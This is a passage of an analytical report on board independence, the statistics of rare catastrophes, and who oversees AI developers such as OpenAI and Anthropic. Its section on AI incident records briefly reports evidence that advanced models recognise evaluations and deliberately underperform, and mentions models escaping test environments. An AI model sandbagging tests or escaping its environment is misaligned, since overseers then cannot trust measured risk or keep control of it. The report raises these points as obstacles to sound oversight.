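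Neither serious nor minor violations were significantly linked to the proportion of insiders on the board, the presence of a lawyer on it, or the presence of a board committee on ethics, social responsibility or the environment. The researchers suggest that committees that meet only a few times a year may be just for show. They cite two earlier studies that also found no benefit from outside directors. One found no link between outside directors and antitrust violations at 384 firms, and the other, a study of 100 firms, found more illegality of various types at those with more outsiders.

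Share ownership was the only board feature that mattered. Companies whose directors and officers owned more valuable stakes committed more serious violations. McKendall and colleagues think this is because compliance is expensive and people with large stakes have more to lose from lower profits. This is compatible with Tan's finding on share-price crashes, since a director with a large stake has reason both to prevent a crash and to avoid paying for pollution controls.

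These findings do not prove that share ownership causes pollution. The study combines directors' shares with those of executives, who run the plants. Companies with a high market value also tend to have both more valuable director and executive stakes and more factories that can break the rules. The study controlled for the number of employees, but a chemical company can have large plants and few workers. It also defined an "outside" director as any director who was not a current or retired manager, which could include the company's lawyer or banker.

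Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2020), in *Renewable Governance*, used a much larger sample of 3,293 companies in 41 countries from 2004 to 2015. They compared environmental scores with six traditional features of good governance, such as a majority of independent directors, a fully independent audit committee and a separate chairman. Each additional feature was associated with a score about 3% higher the following year. Scores were about 9% higher at companies where shareholders could block a director who failed to win a majority of votes, and about 15% higher at companies with at least one woman on the board.

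The researchers think environmental performance depends on whether shareholders can bring in directors with new ideas. Directors may pass every test of independence and still feel loyal to the executives who chose them. The traditional board features made a difference only in countries with strong disclosure rules and investor protection, and made no difference at family-controlled companies.

When laws or outside pressure led companies to change their boards, their environmental scores rose by 5% to 16% after they added women and by 21% to 40% after they adopted majority voting. The final version of the study, by Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2023), uses changes of this kind in Canada and France. This is fairly good evidence that how companies choose directors affects their environmental scores. It is much weaker evidence about independence, since that was only one of the traditional features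 and the study did not examine a forced change in it.

Environmental scores are also a limited measure of harm. Companies do not have to disclose the information behind the scores or have it audited. Many of the 70 items are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company's greenhouse gas emissions relative to its sales are below its industry's median. A company just above the median scores the same on that item as one with ten times the emissions. The data provider's published scores also rank companies against one another, so if every company cut its pollution by half, the average score would stay the same.

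Studies of co-opted directors, who joined the board after the current chief executive took office, support the idea that formal independence is not enough. *Fiduciary duty or loyalty* (2021) found more misconduct at American companies with more co-opted directors, particularly environmental and workplace violations. *Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that co-opted boards had weaker social-responsibility scores, while independent directors who had arrived before the chief executive improved them. Board studies that only count independent directors do not distinguish those who arrived before the chief executive from those who arrived after.

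### What directors bring from other boards

A director's record may matter more than independence. Chen, De Silva and Slechten's *Director appointments, boardroom networks, and firm environmental performance* uses the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which American plants report the chemicals they release into air, water and land. The study matched 18,941 plants to the directors of the companies that owned them between 2000 and 2017, for a total of 288,277 yearly observations.

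For each director, they calculated the share of plants under his or her oversight that had released toxic chemicals in the previous year. A board's record is the average for its members. Where the record was one standard deviation worse, a plant released about 81% more toxic chemicals. The figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of releases, with a coefficient of 1.709 and a standard deviation of 0.348:

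e^(1.709 × 0.348) = e^0.595 = 1.81

Much of this is probably not the directors' doing. Only about 16% of the directors sat on the boards of two or more companies with plants in the database. For the others, the record covers only their own company's plants, and a company that polluted last year will probably pollute this year whoever its directors are.

The researchers tried to remove this problem in two ways. First, they replaced each company's actual board with the one their model of appointments predicted, which reduced the effect to 25%. Second, they looked only at companies whose boards and own pollution records had not changed for two years, so a board's record could change only because of what happened at other companies where its members served. The effect in these companies was 33%. A director who sees another company recycle its waste may bring the idea back. But directors often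 serve at similar companies, so a new technology or regulation could also reduce pollution at both.

The same study casts some doubt on the idea that directors protect outsiders to protect their own careers. The average chance that a company would appoint a particular candidate, or keep an existing director, was 1.9% a year. A pollution record one standard deviation worse reduced that chance by 0.04 percentage points, while a mismatch with the company's own record reduced it by about 1.44 points. A director from a polluting company therefore loses very little in the market for board seats, and may even be a better match for another polluter.

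### Counting 167 studies

Velte (2026), in *Board Independence and Corporate Social Responsibility*, reviewed 167 studies and separated the 109 on what companies report about social responsibility from the 58 on how they perform. The distinction matters because a company can publish a longer sustainability report without reducing any harm.

Velte concludes that independent directors are associated with more reporting in rich and poor countries alike, but with better performance mainly in members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. These are the results for performance:

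| Studies of performance | Positive | Negative | No significant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single OECD country | 19 | 1 | 6 |
| Single country outside the OECD | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Several countries | 13 | 8 | 6 |

The contrast between richer and poorer countries rests on only seven studies outside the OECD. Four of them (57%) were positive, compared with 73% of those in OECD countries. If one more of the seven had been positive, the share would have been 71%. The studies that covered several countries are more worrying, since fewer than half found a benefit and eight found harm.

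The review counts results, whereas a meta-analysis would average them. A small study therefore has as much influence as a huge one, and a tiny benefit counts the same as a large one. Journals may also be more willing to publish a clear positive result than a finding of no effect. Most importantly, 102 of the 167 studies did not try to account for the fact that companies choose their own directors.

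Velte's totals also contain a mistake. Velte lists 103 positive results, 32 negative and 42 insignificant, which adds up to 177, but the figures for the separate groups of studies include only 23 negative results. The 32 is probably 23 with the digits reversed. Correcting it makes the overall balance look somewhat better for independent directors, but most of the results still rest on weak methods.

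### Harm that companies can see and afford

The harms in these studies happen often. In the years that Guo and Wang studied, there were about 4.9 million non-fatal injuries and more than 5,700 deaths a year at American private employers. The manufacturers in McKendall and colleagues' sample averaged almost 14 environmental violations each over three years, and about 53% of the plants in the toxic-release study reported a release in a typical year. A board can check whether things are improving by comparing the latest figures with last year's.

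Regulation makes this easier. Federal agencies set standards for workplace safety and pollution, inspect companies and penalise violations. Plants above a certain size must also report their toxic releases. Directors therefore don't have to work out for themselves what counts as dangerous, and managers can't easily keep all of the figures from them.

Insurance also makes the company pay for some of the harm. American employers generally have to carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injured employees' treatment and part of their lost wages. Among larger employers, those with more claims tend to pay higher premiums. This gives shareholders a reason to prevent injuries before anyone sues. It also fits Caskey and Ozel's finding that earnings pressure increased injuries less where injuries were more expensive for the company.

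The amounts are also small compared with the value of most listed companies. Guo and Wang cite an estimate that work-related injuries and illnesses cost the United States $250 billion a year, or about $51,000 per case. A company with 10,000 employees and 10 cases per 100 workers would have 1,000 cases a year, and preventing 9% of them would save society about $4.6 million. The company could pay for that harm if a court ordered it to, so limited liability gives its owners no reason to neglect it.

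Injuries to employees are also only partly external harm, because employees have contracts with the company. If the work is too dangerous, they can join a union or leave. The company is worse off when skilled people are off work, and some large investors choose companies partly for how they treat their staff. Directors who serve shareholders therefore have reasons to care about injuries. But compensation rarely covers all the harm that a serious injury does to an employee.

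Guo and Wang's study examines a forced change in board independence and counts actual harm, but the people harmed are employees, who have more ways to influence the company than people who live near a plant. The toxic-release study measures pollution that reaches outsiders, but it examines directors' records rather than their independence.

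## Why rare catastrophes cannot be studied the same way

Board studies compare how often something happens at two groups of companies. This works for injuries and environmental violations, because a few hundred companies produce thousands of them. Catastrophes that kill thousands of outsiders are so rare that both groups would probably have none, and researchers could then learn almost nothing about which boards are better by comparing them.

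### What a clean record shows

A clean record does not mean that the risk is zero, but it does put a ceiling on it. Let p be the chance that a company causes a catastrophe in a given year, and n the number of firm-years in the data. If p is the same for every company and year, the chance that nobody causes one is (1 − p)^n. The ceiling is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

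n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true risk were above 3/n, the chance of at least one catastrophe would have been more than 95%, so a record with none is evidence against a risk that high. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, many of whom were then reporting no deaths in their keyhole operations. The paper restricts the rule to n above 30.

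Here is the ceiling for three groups of companies, supposing that none of them had caused a catastrophe:

| Record | Firm-years | Highest plausible yearly risk per company |
|---|---|---|
| Ten AI developers for five years | 50 | 6% |
| The 377 companies in Guo and Wang's injury study, over 13 years | up to 4,901 | 1 in 1,600 |
| The 41-country study of firm value | 196,016 | 1 in 65,000 |

Ten developers would need 3,000 quiet years to bring the ceiling down to 1 in 10,000.

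Even the 6% figure is too reassuring, because the rule is valid only if the risk stays constant and one company's outcomes are independent of another's. Developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so five years without a catastrophe from weaker models reveal little about the next year. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that a technique for bypassing one developer's safeguards may also work on similar systems elsewhere. If developers' systems have the same weaknesses, ten developers provide less evidence than ten unrelated companies would.

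A few years without a catastrophe also do little to settle how dangerous AI is. Suppose one person thinks the whole industry has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, which is Christiano's figure for loss of control over the coming year, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000. Five years without a catastrophe would have an 82% chance if the first person is right and a 99.95% chance if the second is. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should now give the lower figure a 55% probability. What people believed beforehand therefore affects their conclusion much more than the record does. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating such beliefs openly and using all the available information, because a deliberately cautious upper limit can backfire when people use it to make decisions.

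Suppose one kind of board has overseen 50 firm-years without a disaster, and another has overseen 1,000 firm-years with one. The ceiling on the first kind's annual risk is 6%, while the second kind's observed annual rate is 0.1%. Comparing these numbers makes the first kind look 60 times as dangerous, although it has had no disasters. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods this way.

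### How many disasters a study needs

Once disasters do happen, researchers can compare their frequency at companies with and without independent boards. The precision of the comparison depends on the number of disasters, not directly on the number of companies. If there are D₁ disasters in the comparison group and D₂ in an equally large group with independent boards, the uncertainty in the ratio between them is roughly:

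standard error of ln(D₂ / D₁) = √(1/D₁ + 1/D₂)

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For that, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and another 0.84 so that bad luck hides the effect only one time in five. If independent boards multiply the risk by r, then D₂ will be about r × D₁, and the number of disasters needed in the comparison group is:

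D₁ = 2.8² × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

For a halving of the risk, r is 0.5:

D₁ = 7.84 × 3 / 0.480 = 49

For a 9% cut, the size of the fall in injuries that Guo and Wang found, r is 0.91:

D₁ = 7.84 × 2.10 / 0.00889 = about 1,850

Dividing by the yearly risk gives the number of firm-years:

| Effect of independent boards | Disasters needed in the comparison group | Firm-years per group if the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 | Firm-years per group if it is 4% |
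|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by half | 49 | 490,000 | 1,225 |
| Risk falls by 9% | 1,850 | 18.5 million | 46,250 |

If a company's risk of a disaster were 1 in 10,000 a year, detecting a halving of that risk would take 980,000 firm-years of data in total, five times as many as in the 41-country study. At that risk, the companies in Guo and Wang's study would probably not have had a single disaster in 13 years.

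These figures are for a simple comparison, which is reliable only if chance decides which companies get independent boards. A difference-in-differences study has to estimate four disaster rates instead of two, because it needs each group's rate before and after the rule. If the two periods are equally long, detecting a halving of the disaster rate takes about 82 disasters for each of the three rates that the rule does not affect, and about 3.3 million firm-years in total.

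If the risk were higher, the study would need less data but would still be impractical. Suppose an AI developer without independent overseers had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and independent overseers halved that chance. Five developers with such overseers and five without would have to operate for 245 years before the study could detect the difference. By then they would have caused more than 70 catastrophes. If one of these were an irreversible loss of control over AI, the study could not be finished.

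### Why average years are a poor guide

Perhaps researchers could measure the average amount of harm instead of counting disasters. Suppose a company does $1 million of harm to outsiders in an ordinary year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing another $100 billion. In millions of dollars, its expected harm each year is:

1 + 100,000 / 10,000 = 11

A study of 1,000 such firm-years has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case it will put the average at $1 million, which is far too low. If it contains one, it will put the average at about $101 million, which is far too high.

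Now suppose that independent directors cut the ordinary harm by 9%, saving $90,000 a year, but distract managers from the larger danger, raising the chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000. This adds $1 million a year to the expected harm. The reform is bad for the public, but nearly every study of it would find a clear improvement.

Losses like these are heavy-tailed: very large ones are rare, but not rare enough to ignore. In one simple heavy-tailed pattern, each tenfold increase in size makes a loss ten times rarer. Losses of between $1 billion and $10 billion then add as much to the expected total as losses of between $1 million and $10 million, even though they are a thousand times less common. The worst loss in a sample of 1,000 is typically about ten times the worst in a sample of 100, so the past record is a poor guide to how bad things can get. If losses followed a bell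 curve, the same increase in sample size would move the worst loss only from about 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations above the average.

Nobody has enough data to tell whether harm from AI follows this pattern. Nuclear power is a clearer example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors, keeps a list of precursors, which are faults and mishaps that could have led to core damage. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 of them between 2015 and 2024. Two of them account for about 65% of the total estimated risk, so a researcher who studied only the other 72 would miss most of the danger.

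### When a frequent outcome can stand in for a rare one

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test a drug that might prevent deaths many years later. They often use a stand-in, a frequent outcome they can observe sooner, such as blood pressure in place of heart disease. In research on boards, the obvious stand-ins are injuries, small accidents and violations.

A stand-in needs more than a correlation with the outcome that matters. According to Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a test of whether a treatment affects the stand-in must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice this requires the stand-in to predict the true outcome and to capture the treatment's whole effect on it:

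risk of true outcome, given stand-in and treatment = risk of true outcome, given stand-in

In other words, once researchers know a patient's blood pressure, knowing which drug the patient took should not help them predict heart disease. A drug that lowers blood pressure but separately damages the heart fails the test.

Here the treatment is an independent board. Suppose companies with many injuries have four times as many disasters as companies with few, and that a reform raises the share of companies with few injuries from 50% to 70%. The invented figures below are disasters per 10,000 firm-years:

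| | Companies with few injuries | Companies with many injuries | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| After it, if injuries capture the whole effect | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| After it, if boards also cut spending on maintenance | 0.75 | 3.0 | 1.43 |

In the last row, disasters become 14% more common even though injuries fall. Companies with few injuries are still four times as safe as the others, so the correlation that made injuries look like a good stand-in for disasters has not weakened.

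Whether a stand-in works also depends on the treatment. Prentice suggests that smoking histories might be a good stand-in for lung cancer when researchers compare educational programmes, but not when they compare drugs meant to prevent the cancer. Similarly, injuries might be a fair guide to how well better machine maintenance prevents explosions, since maintenance prevents both, but a poor guide to how well a campaign about wearing gloves does.

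Even if injuries were a valid stand-in for disasters, they would not show how large the effect on disasters is. A 9% fall in injuries could go with a 1% or a 50% fall in disasters. Prentice deliberately asks only whether the treatment has an effect, because a link between the sizes of the two effects would be much harder to establish.

The best way to check a stand-in is to collect data on both it and the true outcome. Molenberghs and a co-author restate Prentice's criteria as four conditions, one of which is that the treatment has a significant effect on the true outcome. Testing that condition for catastrophes would take hundreds of thousands of firm-years of data, which the stand-in was meant to make unnecessary. Researchers therefore have to rely on a possibly mistaken argument about how disasters happen.

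### Falling injuries at Texas City

BP made this mistake at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The authorities ordered 43,000 people to stay indoors, and the blast damaged houses three-quarters of a mile away. These figures come from the federal Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

The board also urged BP to commission an outside review of safety at its five American refineries. James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the resulting BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, from process safety, which concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other faults that can cause an explosion. BP had greatly improved its personal safety,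 but the panel found that the company "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance", and that this created a false sense of confidence.

In July 2004, eight months before the explosion, managers at Texas City told a senior BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". But according to the CSB, leaks and similar releases had risen by 52% between 2002 and 2004, from 399 to 607 a year. The stack that overflowed in 2005 had already had eight serious releases of flammable material, and neither BP nor the refinery's previous owner had investigated them.

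The injury rate was the number of recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, much like the rate in Guo and Wang's study. BP also counted deaths, but gave a death no more weight than an injury. The rate fell partly because BP worked on it directly. In 2004 a programme to correct workers' behaviour produced 48,000 safety observations, but it did not typically look at the equipment or how managers ran the plant. Meanwhile the refinery was cutting costs and putting off repairs. In 2003 it also stopped counting completed process-safety tasks towards bonuses, and the completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

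BP's directors were monitoring process safety too, but they relied on information from management. The panel found that the company combined its refineries' figures as it passed them upwards, which made problems at a single refinery hard to see. Even fully independent directors might have been misled in the same way if they had no other source of information. The federal workplace safety agency could also miss process safety problems because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

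One refinery isn't enough to establish how often injury rates are misleading, and the warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. Measuring how well leaks predict explosions would require leak records from refineries that never exploded. Unlike a sprained ankle, though, a leak can lead to an explosion. The panel therefore recommended that BP develop better indicators of process safety, including ones that give warning before an accident.

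### Near misses in nuclear power

People who work in nuclear safety have a good reply to the statistical problem. They can learn from events that went only part of the way to a meltdown, so they don't need to wait for 49 meltdowns. The NRC has run a programme for this since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) explains how it works.

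Analysts start with an event such as the loss of outside electricity to a plant. They draw an event tree, a diagram of what would have to fail next for the core to suffer damage, and estimate the probability of each failure from experience and tests. They also allow for the chance that operators would fix the problem in time. Suppose the backup generators fail to start one time in 200, and operators then fail to restore power in time on one occasion in ten. The chance that the loss of power leads to core damage is:

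1/200 × 1/10 = 1/2,000

Adding up these chances for all the events gives an accident rate. If plants lost outside power 40 times in 1,000 reactor-years, the estimate would be:

40 × 1/2,000 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year

With no accidents in those 1,000 reactor-years, the rule of three could only put the risk below 3 in 1,000, a limit 150 times as high. The extra precision comes from breaking a rare accident into steps that are common enough to measure.

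The programme's first major study examined about 19,400 reports from American plants and found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979. From these it estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 0.16. The yearly number of precursors had not fallen, so a simple count of these near misses would not have shown the improvement. But they were less dangerous on average, which the analysts attributed partly to more reliable systems and additional protection.

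Several things made these records informative. The law requires plants to report every failure or degradation of a safety function, and every departure from the conditions of their licence. NRC inspectors stationed permanently at each plant would notice an unreported event, and penalties are severe, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". The reports follow a standard format. The number of reactor-years is known exactly, and the plants are similar enough that experience at one is useful for another. Above all, engineers understand the steps that lead from a small failure to a damaged core.

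The system also collects events that turn out not to matter. According to Hunter, plants submitted 165 reports in 2024, and analysts found that only nine described precursors, meaning events with at least about a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage. The analysts added a tenth precursor from an inspection finding that the plant had not reported.

Aviation has some of the same advantages. Airlines know how many flights they operate, aircraft record data on ordinary flights as well as on those that go wrong, and many airlines fly the same models. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially. These reports help identify hazards, but they can't give a reliable rate of mistakes because nobody knows how many go unreported.

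Near-miss analysis has limits even in nuclear power. An event tree includes only the sequences that somebody thought of, and the earliest trees covered just four kinds of initial event. In 1990 analysts identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them. Sattison also warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports, since the selection criteria and models changed so often.

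### AI incident records as data

The AI incident records of 2025 and 2026 fall far short of these conditions. Mandatory reporting covers only part of the industry's activity. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but Mehta notes that tools developers build purely for their own use remain largely outside any formal regime. This gap is serious because developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. In the United States, neither of the two federal bodies that Mehta considers as possible recipients of incident reports can require them.

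The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of near miss that a precursor programme would examine, but California's reporting law did not cover it. Similar laws in New York and Illinois are not yet in force. A nuclear plant, by contrast, has to report a faulty backup generator even if nothing else goes wrong.

Incident counts are also hard to convert into rates. If recorded incidents doubled in a year while the number of tasks AI agents carried out tripled, the rate per task would have fallen by a third. To calculate such rates, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents had carried out, with what permissions and under how much supervision. News reports and voluntary disclosures, which supply much of the public record, rarely include this information.

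Developers can get some of the missing numbers by testing a model on the same task thousands of times and counting the failures. But Mehta cites evidence that advanced models can recognise some evaluations and deliberately underperform on them. If a model, unlike a backup generator, behaves differently when it is being tested, its failure rate in tests may be a poor estimate of its failure rate in use.

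The largest gap is the lack of an agreed event tree, which would set out the possible steps from an initial failure to a catastrophe. When a model gets out of its test environment, nobody can say with much confidence whether the chance of that leading to a catastrophe was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 million. That chance depends on what the model would have done next, how quickly people would have noticed and whether they could have stopped it. Engineers have measured failure rates for pumps and valves over decades, but developers often replace an AI model within months. Combining data from several models would give a larger sample, but the older ones may fail in different ways. The nuclear programme faced a milder version of this problem because risk models of a single plant had too little data and risk models of all plants together were too crude.

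Incident records still show what can happen. One escape from a test environment proves that such escapes are possible, and other developers can check whether their own systems have the same weakness. The records are much less useful for comparing overseers, because a good overseer may increase the number of reports. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents a year and records 20 of them. New independent directors reduce incidents to 80 a year but also encourage staff to speak up, so the company now records half of them. The recorded count doubles from 20 to 40, and a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the directors had made the company more dangerous.

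## Who oversees AI developers, and what they are independent of

The overseers of AI developers can't be ranked by counting catastrophes, so they have to be judged by what they are allowed to do and whom they answer to. Companies usually describe them as independent, but the word can mean several things.

### Four meanings of independence

- Independence from management means having no job at the company and no material tie to the people who run it. This is roughly what stock exchanges require.
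- Independence from shareholders means that investors can't choose the overseer or dismiss them for putting something else first.
- Independence from commercial success means that the overseer gains nothing when the company makes more money.
- Independence from the field's shared beliefs means not taking for granted what most people who build AI take for granted, such as that a rival will build a dangerous system if they don't.

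An overseer can be independent in one way but not in others. A retired banker who was elected by investors and owns $5 million of the company's shares may be independent only of management. A computer science professor who was appointed by a charity and owns no shares may be independent of management, shareholders and profits, but see the risks the same way as former students who work at the company.

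Studies of board independence test only independence from management. The 2003 listing rules changed how many directors had ties to executives, but shareholders still elected the board. Some studies, such as Tan's, look at directors' shareholdings, which bear on their independence from commercial success.

### Who appoints the overseers and what they can stop

The table compares the arrangements at four large developers in late 2026. The entries for OpenAI rely on its charter and its agreements with two state attorneys general, which *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) analyses in detail. The entries for Anthropic rely mainly on its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public.

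| Overseer | Who appoints them | Who can remove them | Legal duty | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Its existing directors | Its existing directors | The mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | Model releases, through its safety committee; some major deals; changes to the company's stated purpose |
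| Board of the company, OpenAI Group | The Foundation | The Foundation; other shareholders, within limits | Only the mission on safety and security; otherwise a balance of interests | Any company decision, by majority vote |
| Anthropic's trustees | The existing trustees | The other trustees, when a one-year term ends | A balance of interests | Nothing directly |
| Anthropic's board | The trust elects four of seven; the founders can elect three | The trust, for its four | A balance of interests | Any company decision, by majority vote |
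| Boards of Alphabet and Meta | Shareholders, with founders holding most votes | Shareholders | The company and its shareholders | Any company decision, by majority vote |

The "balance of interests" comes from Delaware law. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a weight of 20%, or far more. A court will accept the directors' decision if they are informed and have no personal conflict, and if a person of sound judgement could have approved it. Directors also owe no duty that members of the public could enforce.

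### OpenAI

OpenAI's charter goes further than the law requires. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The attorneys general of California and Delaware apparently insisted on this before letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025. In the earlier example of an AI release, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the shareholders' expected gain of $15 billion. No other company in the table has a rule this strict. If the Foundation failed to enforce it, the attorneys general could step in, but it is unclear whether anyone else could.

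The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over releases. When the board set it up in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors leading it, according to OpenAI (2024). The committee can now require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk limits. Its chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The current chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

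Most of the other Foundation directors also sit on the company's board. In July 2026 two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, takes this as a sign that OpenAI is preparing for a stock market listing, which could come as soon as 2027. Unless somebody has left since the end of 2025, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the company, so the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is held mostly by those directors themselves.

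The attorneys general also require most of the company's directors to be independent. These directors can't be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. But the company's board decides whether a director has such a relationship or interest, much as under stock exchange rules.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He can help block a release, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he has no vote there on the budget or the choice of chief executive. He also works for the federal body that evaluates advanced AI models, where he will stay out of model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI.

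Christiano is an insider who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. But according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. An overseer's career is therefore a poor guide to whether they will question the field's assumptions. However, Christiano is only one member of the committee, and the other Foundation directors could remove him.

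The Foundation is not independent of the company's commercial success. It owned 26% of the company after the restructuring and will get more shares if the company reaches a certain value. In the example above, $3.9 billion of the shareholders' $15 billion gain would go to the Foundation. The directors can't keep this money, but they decide which causes receive it, and Fried and Reiter think this control could make them less willing to give up profit.

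Other shareholders have little power over the board. Holders of two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation doesn't own can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. In October 2025 Microsoft owned 27% of the company, while employees and other investors owned 47%. If each share carried one vote, those employees and investors had 64% of these votes (47/74), so they needed Microsoft's support to remove a director. The Foundation could then choose the replacement. A listing would add many shareholders but would not by itself change the rule on removing directors.

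### Anthropic

Anthropic is a listed company. It sold shares in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion after costs, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). No rule requires its directors to put safety above profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, distinguishes it from an ordinary company.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company (Anthropic, 2026). The trust's shares carry no right to dividends or sale proceeds. The trustees are therefore more independent of commercial success than OpenAI's Foundation is. They choose their own successors, in consultation with the company.

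The other trustees in October were the global health expert Neil "Buddy" Shah, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who works on national security. One place was vacant. None of the three is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". People from other fields may be less likely to share the beliefs of AI developers, but they will find it harder to tell whether a model is dangerous. The trustees have no veto over releases, so if they were worried about one, they would have to persuade or replace the directors.

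The trust can lose its majority on the board through a single vacancy. In October, one of its four seats was empty, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the chief executive could break a tie under the certificate of incorporation then in force.

The founders also have a great deal of power. Before the listing, Anthropic planned to issue a special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, enough to elect the three directors whom the trust does not. The trust also does not fully control one of its four seats, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If the trust fills this seat, or removes its director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve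 the decision and put it to a vote of employees.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls its board. The trust was meant to make the board more independent of shareholders, but the resulting exemption has allowed the board to be less independent of management. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

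Investors may also be able to change the trust itself. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who helped design it, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough majority of shareholders can amend it without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time. Anthropic had not disclosed the required figure by May 2026, and the trust agreement was still private in early October. If the rule counts votes rather than shares, outside investors would now need the founders' support to amend the trust this way.

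### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta have ordinary boards. Shareholders elect the directors every year, but special shares have long given Larry Page and Sergey Brin a majority of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg a majority at Meta.

The directors may hold back a dangerous model if they believe this is good for the company in the long run, but the case against Meta showed that they don't have to put the public first. Neither company has a separate body, like OpenAI's committee, that can overrule the board on a release.

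Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, can vote out any of its directors, so even those who pass every stock exchange test of independence depend on him for their seats. Founder control could occasionally help the public, because a founder with most of the votes can give up profit for safety without fearing investors. But he can just as easily ignore directors who ask him to do so. Anthropic's founders have some of the same freedom. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of the company's five classes of common stock was for sale.

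### What the companies have put in writing

Overseers also need people inside the company who will tell them what is going wrong, as the Texas City explosion showed. AI developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, and who is responsible for what, in documents called safety frameworks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. On risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so companies could improve their governance a lot by adopting practices that others already use. The gap between the median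 and the best combined score was smaller for the other kinds of criteria, such as risk analysis, on which no company scored well.

The companies scored lowest on having people inside the company who might challenge management. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. The frameworks often left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

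The scores measure what companies have promised, not what they do. A company with a vague document would score badly even if its informal habits were good, and ignoring an impressive document would not lower a company's score. Some of the frameworks have changed since they were scored. But a trustee or committee member will find it harder to hold managers to a vague commitment.

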